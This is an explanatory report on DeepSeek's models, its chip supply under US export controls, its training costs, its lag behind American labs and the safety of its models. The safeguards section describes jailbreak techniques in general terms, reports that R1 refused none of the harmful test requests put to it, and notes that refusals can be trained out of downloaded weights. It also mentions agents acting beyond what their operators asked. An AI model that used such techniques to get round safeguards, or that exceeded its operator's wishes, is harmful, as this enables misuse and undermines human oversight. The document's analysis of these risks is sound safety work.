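# DeepSeek: near-frontier AI under chip export controls, and the safety of its models

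## DeepSeek and the question about its safety

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes nearly all of them for anyone to download. It became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 performed almost as well as the best American models of the time, although American export controls limited the chips DeepSeek could buy. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

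R1 also soon drew attention for its safety. It refused none of a set of harmful requests from Cisco researchers, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. People still disagree about why a company that could build such a capable model released it with such weak protections.

### From hedge fund to AI company

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, studied engineering at Zhejiang University and began his career by applying machine learning to finance. He and two former classmates founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models rather than human managers to choose its trades. The fund built its own computing clusters, and by 2021 Liang was buying large numbers of Nvidia chips for a separate AI project. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a laboratory to research artificial general intelligence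 (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In July 2023 it spun the laboratory off as DeepSeek.

High-Flyer also funded the new company. Venture capital investors were reluctant because they doubted they could sell their stakes at a profit any time soon. DeepSeek said in 2024 that it was focusing on research and had no immediate plans for commercial products. It recruited many of its staff straight from university. Lee Kai-fu, who founded the rival Chinese developer 01.AI, attributes DeepSeek's low costs to the skill of the hedge fund's engineers in scheduling work and managing memory on the chips. In The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, he also guessed that DeepSeek's models trail the American frontier by roughly 10 percent in capability.

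By late 2026 Tencent, the Chinese internet group, had put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round and become its largest outside investor, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*. In November, market reports described a second round of 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $16 billion), which valued the company at 607.8 billion yuan. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) lists the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the new shareholders. DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares and had set up a team to build coding tools that compete with those of the American developer Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). DeepSeek had very different resources when it trained R1, which matters for any comparison of its safeguards then and now.

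### The models

DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company's record of updates for developers, gives the exact dates of the releases. Four digits at the end of a model's name give the month and day of that version. Since V4, "Pro" has marked the larger model of a generation and "Flash" the smaller and cheaper one. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it consists of.

| Date | Model | What changed |
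|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | General chat model; DeepSeek merged it with its coding model in September 2024 to make V2.5 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New general model, whose base version became the starting point for R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | First major reasoning model |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Update to R1; score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, up from 70.0 to 87.5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model that can answer directly or reason first |
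| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Successor to V3.1, with a temporary variant, Speciale, that focused on reasoning |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, V4 Flash with 284 billion |
| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro-0813 | Official version of V4 Pro, stronger at long tasks with software tools |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | New architecture with 552 billion parameters; takes images as well as text |
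| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Update to V4.1 Flash with the same architecture |

DeepSeek released models at a faster pace in the second half of 2026. It wanted to regain ground from faster-moving Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), and it released two versions of V4.1 Flash within three months of that report.

V4.1-Flash-1017 appears to have been the newest released model in early December 2026. The log's latest entry, of 13 November, adds features for developers but no new model. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* still described V4.1 Flash on 2 December as the model carrying DeepSeek's user traffic. DeepSeek (2026) mentioned the coming launch of a larger V4.1 Pro when it introduced V4.1 Flash. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) claimed in November, on thin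 evidence, that the company was already testing V4.1 Pro on users without an announcement. One software developer had run his private set of 50 tasks on the V4 Pro that DeepSeek was then serving, and it completed 32, compared with 24 for the August version.

### Open weights and the training behind them

A language model is a neural network that builds an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify without needing permission, though in practice this takes powerful hardware. Webster (2026) points out that people who download a model can use it however they like, including for cyber attacks.

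Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient of openness, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that the public can download under various licences. DeepSeek is close to the open end. Since R1, it has released its main models under the MIT License, which allows copying, modification and commercial use. It also publishes technical reports, but it does not offer its training data on the same terms. DeepSeek calls its models "open-source", though "open-weight" is more exact.

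The training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to reason, follow instructions and refuse. DeepSeek describes both stages in a document for users, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, where it calls the second "optimization training". In that stage, its researchers train the model on pairs of questions and answers, some written by hand and some produced automatically, and add safety data meant to align the model with human values.

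In July 2026, DeepSeek redid the post-training of the small V4 Flash from its April preview, without changing the model's architecture or size. By the company's own figures, the result far outscored the preview of the much larger V4 Pro on tests of long, tool-using tasks. A developer, or anyone else with the weights and enough computing power, can therefore change how a finished model behaves through post-training alone.

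### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the hosted service

Safeguards, which keep a model from giving harmful help, come in two forms. The first is trained refusals, which the model learns in post-training. They are part of the weights, so every downloaded copy has them, but the person who downloads the model can train them away. The second is filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. They protect only the service where they are installed.

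The hosted service is the model as DeepSeek runs it on its website, in its app and through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. On the website and in the app, safety checks work alongside the model. Since 13 November 2026, developers who use the API have been able to switch on a similar check, in which DeepSeek reviews the request and the answer and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. The check is optional, but DeepSeek tells developers who serve the public to turn it on and to meet their own legal duties on content review, registration and labelling. The model is also available as a file of weights, which includes none of these checks.

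That makes test results harder to interpret. Tests through the app measure the model and its filters together, while tests on downloaded weights measure only the trained refusals. A model name on the hosted service can also come to refer to a different model. When V4.1 Flash came out, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and sent requests for the old name to the new model for the time being. It had planned the same for V4 Pro, but kept that model running after users asked for it. Downloaded weights don't change, and DeepSeek releases updates as separate files. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide for people who run the model on their own machines, lists both the September and October weights, so a tester can still compare them.

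A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. It may wrap the request in a story or role-play, split it into harmless-looking parts, or put it in code. Testers usually measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answers. Cisco's result for R1 corresponds to a rate of 100 percent.

The figure looks more exact than it is. It depends on which requests the tester chose, whether they were plain questions or jailbreaks, how many attempts each one got, and who judged whether an answer was harmful. One tester may count a vague answer about explosives as a success, while another counts it as a failure. This makes rates from different tests hard to compare, so a single test that gives several models the same requests is much more informative.

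### Three things called safety

Most of the public argument about R1 was about *refusal of harmful requests*, meaning whether the model refuses to help someone who wants to write malware or spread false information. In these cases the danger comes from the user, and the model does what the user wants. Developers may disagree about which requests are harmful. DeepSeek's document for users lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as the widely recognised concerns about misuse, but does not mention weapons or cyber attacks.

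*Control of agents* is a separate form of safety. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, for example by editing code and running it. It may do something its operator did not ask for or would have forbidden, even when nobody means harm. A model could refuse every request for malware and still delete the wrong files. This problem hardly arose with R1 as a chatbot, but DeepSeek has since moved towards agents. The prototype coding agent it released on 31 October 2026 can follow developers' group chats and propose fixes without being asked.

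*Care in release* concerns the company's decisions rather than the model's behaviour. It covers what a developer tests before it publishes a model and what result would make it withhold the weights. In December 2024, a month before R1, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments. These closely resemble the promises leading AI developers made at an international summit in Seoul earlier that year, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), and include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Two years later DeepSeek published its own policy setting conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy sorts models into three levels by comparing them with the best open-weight models and with the global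 frontier, with stricter rules at each level, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

Good results in one of these areas are weak evidence about the others. A company can publish a careful release policy for a model that is easy to jailbreak, or train firm refusals into a model and then release its weights with little thought about who might remove those refusals.

Data protection is a separate issue, although news coverage often mixed it with the others. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025 because of how the company handles users' data. Those concerns would remain even if R1 had refused every harmful request, but they largely disappear for someone who runs the weights on a private machine.

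### The question and three possible answers

Why were R1's safeguards so weak, and does the same explanation fit the models that came after it? The answer matters more as the models improve, because a refusal that is easy to get round does little harm when the model could not have helped much anyway. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software, DeepSeek reported scores of 76.7 for V4 Flash at the end of July 2026 and 88.1 for V4.1 Flash six weeks later. There are three possible explanations for the weak safeguards, and more than one may be true.

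The *trade-off explanation* is that a developer that is behind and short of computing power gives up safety to gain speed. CSIS similarly argues that DeepSeek sacrificed protections for speed, but attributes the pressure to the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions rather than to a shortage of chips.

According to the *norms explanation*, DeepSeek aimed at a different standard of safety, set by China's law, market and culture. If so, R1 failed tests that its makers were not trying to pass, and more chips alone would not have changed the result.

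The *open-release explanation* attributes the weakness to releasing open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can monitor how people use their hosted models and step in, but a developer that has published its weights can do neither for the copies that other people run. If this explanation is right, an American company with plenty of computing power would have much the same problem after releasing the weights of a comparable model.

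## How much computing power DeepSeek had and how far behind it was

The trade-off explanation depends on DeepSeek having been short of computing power and behind its American rivals. Both claims are broadly true, but the shortage was milder when DeepSeek trained R1 than it later became, and estimates of the lag range from about two months to more than a year, depending on who measured it and when.

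### What the American controls denied

Training a large language model takes thousands of specialised processors, called GPUs, working together for weeks. Nvidia makes most of them. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips just within the limits.

| Date | Decision | Effect on Chinese buyers |
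|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts chips that combine high processing power with fast links to other chips | Lost the A100 and the newer H100, but could still buy versions with slower links, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | US drops the test of link speed and judges chips mainly by processing power | Lost the A800 and H800; Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 for them |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | Lost the H20 |
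| Summer 2025 | US lets H20 sales resume for a share of the revenue; Beijing then blocks imports | Still could not rely on getting the H20 |
| December 2025 | US agrees to sales of the H200, a stronger relative of the H100 | Gained permission to buy it, but had received none by late April 2026 |

The H800 was legal because the 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded a limit on processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. To make the H800, Nvidia cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and left its processing power for AI work almost unchanged.

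Slower links between chips slow down training because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split it across many chips, which exchange partial results at every step of training. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so a cluster of H800s does less work in the same time than an equal number of H100s. DeepSeek's engineers recovered much of the lost time by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time.

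The H20 was cut back much further, to roughly 15 percent of the H100's processing power, although its fast memory makes it useful for running a finished model. It was the strongest chip Nvidia could sell in China until Beijing blocked it, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). Sales of the H200 then stalled because the US and Chinese governments both approved them but disagreed about the conditions. By November 2026 Nvidia could legally ship the H20 and H200 if it gave the US government 25 percent of the proceeds, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, remained off limits. President Trump had suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weaker version, then changed his mind.

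The 2022 controls also covered the equipment for making advanced chips, as Stanford HAI notes. This limits the substitutes that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei can produce.

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 mainly on H800s, a weakened version of Nvidia's best chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The export controls had their full effect later, when DeepSeek needed many more chips and could no longer legally import even H800s.

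### Chips on record and disputed totals

DeepSeek inherited a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer, its parent hedge fund, built before the controls began. DeepSeek's engineers described the cluster in a 2024 technical paper. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, thinks the group has run its own data centre since about 2019. He argued in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, a February 2025 interview, that this experience explains much of the company's skill at using its chips efficiently.

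DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, but it has never published a full inventory of its chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Soon afterwards the research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but its figure covered the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H20 as well as the H100. It thought about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s.

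The difference matters because Nvidia could legally sell H800s and H20s to China for a time, but never H100s. A large total number of chips is therefore not in itself evidence of smuggling. Outsiders have to infer the number from purchases, spending and industry sources, and DeepSeek and High-Flyer may share machines. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s. An American official claimed in June 2025 that DeepSeek also had large volumes of H100s, but published no evidence.

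### The Blackwell allegations

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reported that buyers had ordered the chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, and that the equipment was then taken apart and shipped to China under false descriptions. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it followed up every tip. PhoneArena also reported that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C.

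In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official repeated the accusation and said the chips were in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government got this information, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, and this time DeepSeek did not respond. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

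Technical evidence followed in November. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a group called Unemployment Labs, looked for traces of the hardware in the published weights. Before training, software fills a model with random starting values, dividing the work among the chip's processing units. Chips with different numbers of units put the same random numbers in different places. Training changes most of the values, but a few remain unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text. DePue searched for the combination of random seed and chip layout that would reproduce the unchanged values.

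Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DePue then checked the answer on real chips. An H100 reproduced the surviving values in V3, which fits DeepSeek's account, since all Hopper chips leave the same pattern. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of values he had selected from V4 Flash. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. Financial Express reported that DePue's group also ran the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and that it gave the right answer every time.

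This is strong evidence that a Blackwell chip generated the starting values for V4 Flash. The evidence is weaker for V4 Pro, because an AMD chip with half its units switched off could leave the same pattern, though DePue thinks that very unlikely. He found no readable pattern in V4.1 Flash. The researchers wrote that the result "supports, without proving" the idea that Blackwells were also used for training, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

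The match is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's denial, but it doesn't prove smuggling. The weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them, and a Chinese company can apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Buying them abroad is subject to export licensing rules, which Commerce Department guidance from May 2026 applies anywhere in the world if the recipient's parent company is headquartered in China. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, admitted that Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). His admission makes the allegation more plausible but doesn't tie any of those chips to DeepSeek.

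DePue estimated that training V4 Flash would have taken 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. He estimated that V4 Pro would have needed thousands for two to three months. These numbers are similar in scale to The Information's "several thousand" and far below the 160,000 chips DeepSeek now wants for a single data centre.

### The move to Huawei

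DeepSeek has tried to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Running finished models on the Ascend chips (inference) has gone much better than training new ones.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Earlier reports had attributed R2's delay to a shortage of Nvidia chips, according to CNews's *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026). The two accounts are consistent, since a shortage of Nvidia chips would have given DeepSeek more reason to try Huawei's. DeepSeek never released a model called R2.

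V4 came out in April 2026 with software adapted to Huawei's chips. The Standard reported that Huawei's Ascend 950PR was well ahead of Nvidia's H20 but behind the H200. DeepSeek told customers that V4 Pro could become much cheaper once Huawei shipped its new systems in volume, and that capacity would be tight until then. A shortage of chips was therefore limiting how many people DeepSeek could serve, as well as what it could train.

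In June the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The government has an interest in Huawei's success, but if its claim is correct, even a very large model can go through post-training, the stage that teaches refusals, on a modest number of Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training more generally, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). Wu, Denain and Ho of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, read job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies for clues about their hardware. Their best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that these companies often use domestic chips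 for inference but rarely for large pre-training runs.

DeepSeek's larger plans depend on Huawei's factories. It wants at least 160,000 new Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. Huawei expected to make only a few hundred thousand in 2026, and filling the order could take more than a year, according to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. In September the plan was to use the chips only for inference. Two months later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cited a Chinese newspaper report that DeepSeek would also train its next generation of models on Ascend chips. The training would take place in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). Either DeepSeek changed its mind in the autumn or one of the reports is wrong. The plan is more ambitious than anything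 DeepSeek is known to have done on Huawei hardware.

### The 5.6 million dollar model

Much of the surprise about DeepSeek in January 2025 came from a single number. The company reported in its technical paper on V3 that training had cost 5.576 million dollars. The calculation counts GPU-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour:

- pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text: 2,664,000 GPU-hours
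- training the model to handle longer inputs: 119,000 GPU-hours
- post-training: 5,000 GPU-hours

The total is 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or just under 57 days (about 1,360 hours) on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 costs 2 dollars an hour, which brings the cost to 5,576,000 dollars.

The arithmetic is sound, and the number of GPU-hours is plausible for a model of this design. But it was misleading to compare the resulting 5.6 million dollars with what American companies spend in total. DeepSeek stated in the same paper that the figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out failed runs, salaries, data and the price of the hardware, since DeepSeek used its own chips and the 2 dollars per GPU-hour is a notional rent. SemiAnalysis estimated that the group had spent about 1.6 billion dollars on servers over the years.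 That estimate is uncertain too, because it depends on the disputed chip count, but it concerns the spending of the whole laboratory, which DeepSeek's figure was never meant to cover.

It is fairer to compare V3's training cost with that of a single training run elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that basis, V3 was several times cheaper to train than an American model released six months earlier. That is an impressive saving, but smaller than the hundredfold one some headlines implied.

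Turning the V3 base model into R1 cost much less than V3 itself. DeepSeek later put this additional cost at 294,000 dollars, according to CNews.

V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's rate, which was less than 0.2 percent of the model's total training compute. DeepSeek could have trained the model on many more refusals without noticeably reducing the computing power for anything else. If the chip shortage weakened R1's safeguards, it must have done so indirectly, for example by taking up the time and attention of a small staff.

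### Short of chips, not of money

Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the ban on advanced chips was. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were less efficient. He said less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again, to about four times as much.

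His behaviour fits what he said. After R1's success he turned away investors because he wanted to keep the spirit of a research project and worried about outside influence on his decisions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *DeepSeek може випустити нову ШІ-модель у квітні, засновник не хоче продавати акції*. He was especially careful with investors linked to the state, since ties to Beijing could make DeepSeek's models harder to introduce abroad. Bank of China had offered the company a cheap loan. DeepSeek may have less money than its rivals, but mostly by choice.

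DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about 7.4 billion dollars) in its first outside funding round, in June 2026. Liang contributed around 20 billion yuan of this, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Most investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, without voting rights, and could not sell for five years. The exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights.

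DeepSeek's autumn funding round had an initial target of 50 billion yuan and raised about twice that. DeepSeek briefly paused the round after remarks about competition with the United States, widely attributed to Liang, spread on social media, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Liang still firmly controls the company, though his stake fell from 81.65 to 67.4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than 100 billion dollars, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, many times as much as DeepSeek.

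With more money, DeepSeek can get some more computing power by renting machines abroad, paying for a new data centre and placing large orders with Huawei. But it still cannot legally import the best chips at any price, and Huawei cannot make enough of the alternatives. In October 2026, when the new funding was almost complete, Shan and Patel (2026) concluded in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, written for SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

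This history fits poorly with the simplest form of the trade-off explanation, that commercial pressure made DeepSeek rush. In early 2025 the company had no outside shareholders, and Xu told ChinaTalk that it was under no pressure to make money. It may still have hurried for prestige or research. Commercial pressure is a more plausible motive in late 2026, now that the company has new shareholders and plans to list on the stock market in 2027.

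### How far behind

The lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. It matters for safety because when a leading closed model gains a dangerous capability, the lag is roughly how long it takes before anyone can download the weights of a model that has it too.

The most detailed measurement of a DeepSeek model comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) tested the V4 Pro preview in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

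CAISI's method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five fields equally. It then converts ability into a score on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving.

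The size of the gap varied greatly between fields:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Research and olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
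| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on every mathematics test but fell well behind in hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench, although CAISI had to estimate the hacking score from part of the test. PortBench and the puzzle set are not public, so a developer cannot train or tune a model on their questions. That would explain some of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. A company also chooses which results to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance.

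CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has an interest in the results. But it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so bad configuration is unlikely to explain the low results. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper to use on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. V4 Pro's costs ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

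Other organisations have measured broader groups of models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

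These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Epoch's three-month figure covers open-weight models from every country, including American ones such as Meta's Llama, while its seven-month figure covers Chinese models whether or not their weights are open. CAISI's eight-month figure compares one DeepSeek model with the American frontier and gives a lot of weight to fields where that model is weak. The lag also depends on the choice of tests, and would be very short if measured only on competition mathematics. All of these methods use public release dates, but companies test their models internally before release, so the gap between the laboratories may be longer or shorter.

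There is little sign that the lag in months grew between V3 and V4. Amodei, who was arguing for tighter export controls, wrote in January 2025 that V3 performed close to American models that were seven to ten months older. CAISI's estimate of the lag for V4 Pro falls inside that range, and its trend lines for the two countries stay roughly eight months apart. The gap was smaller for a while with R1, which appeared four months after OpenAI released a preview of its own reasoning model, o1. CAISI's April result does not cover V4.1 Flash or the August version of V4 Pro, so the lag may have changed since.

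If American models improve faster, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag stays at eight months. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored around 460 points higher than GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

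## Model design and engineering that saved computing power

DeepSeek designed its models to do less arithmetic and store less in memory for each token than other models of their size. It also wrote software that keeps chips busy while data travels between them. R1 has the same architecture as V3, so the V3 techniques described here apply to R1.

Some of this work made up for the H800's slow links, while the rest would have helped on any chip. A chip shortage would have weakened R1's safeguards mainly by taking up staff time, so only time spent on work that the controls made necessary counts towards that effect.

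### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the model's parameters. A dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, uses all of these parameters to process every token.

A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward network into many smaller networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few. V3 does this in 58 of its 61 layers, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each of these layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others. A router picks eight of the 256 for each token:

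1. It compares the token's vector u with a learned vector eᵢ for each expert and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1: sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ).
2. It keeps the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. The layer adds the weighted outputs of the eight experts to the output of the shared expert and the original vector: h = u + E_shared(u) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(u).

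V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, so the work is divided much more finely than by subject. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) uses a common simplification when it describes the experts as specialised models, one for maths and another for coding.

DeepSeek did not invent the method. Google used it for machine translation in 2020, and the French developer Mistral released an open-weight model of this kind, Mixtral 8x7B, in late 2023. Mixtral uses 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on building new variants of existing models. DeepSeek has gone much further in reducing the active share:

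| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

The main drawback of this design is how much memory it needs. Any token may need any expert, so the chips must hold all 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. DeepSeek's hosted service used at least 320 chips together to generate V3's answers. Running a single copy for private use takes far less hardware. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) mention software that runs the complete model on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens per second. This makes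 it cheaper to run V3 or R1 without the filters on DeepSeek's hosted service.

Uneven use of the experts is another problem. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts become a bottleneck while other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, bᵢ. The router picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but calculates the weights of their outputs from sᵢ alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. This spreads the work without distorting how much each expert contributes to the result. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. On the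 hosted service, it runs extra copies of the busiest experts and updates the selection about every ten minutes.

Mixture of experts saves computing power on any chip, but it suits the H800 badly in one respect, because experts on different chips have to exchange data constantly.

### How much computing V3 took

Researchers estimate the computing power behind a language model with a simple formula. For each token of text, training takes about six operations per active parameter. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and about four go into working out how to correct the parameters. With N active parameters and D tokens, the total is

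C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on the same amount of text would take 6 × 405 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 11 times as much computing, even though Llama has fewer parameters in total. V3 outperformed Llama overall in DeepSeek's own tests.

The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention. Zhao and colleagues include it and calculate that, for texts of 4,096 tokens, V3 uses 250 billion operations per token and the Llama model uses 2,448 billion. Including attention lowers the ratio between the two models slightly, to about ten, and raises the estimate for V3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

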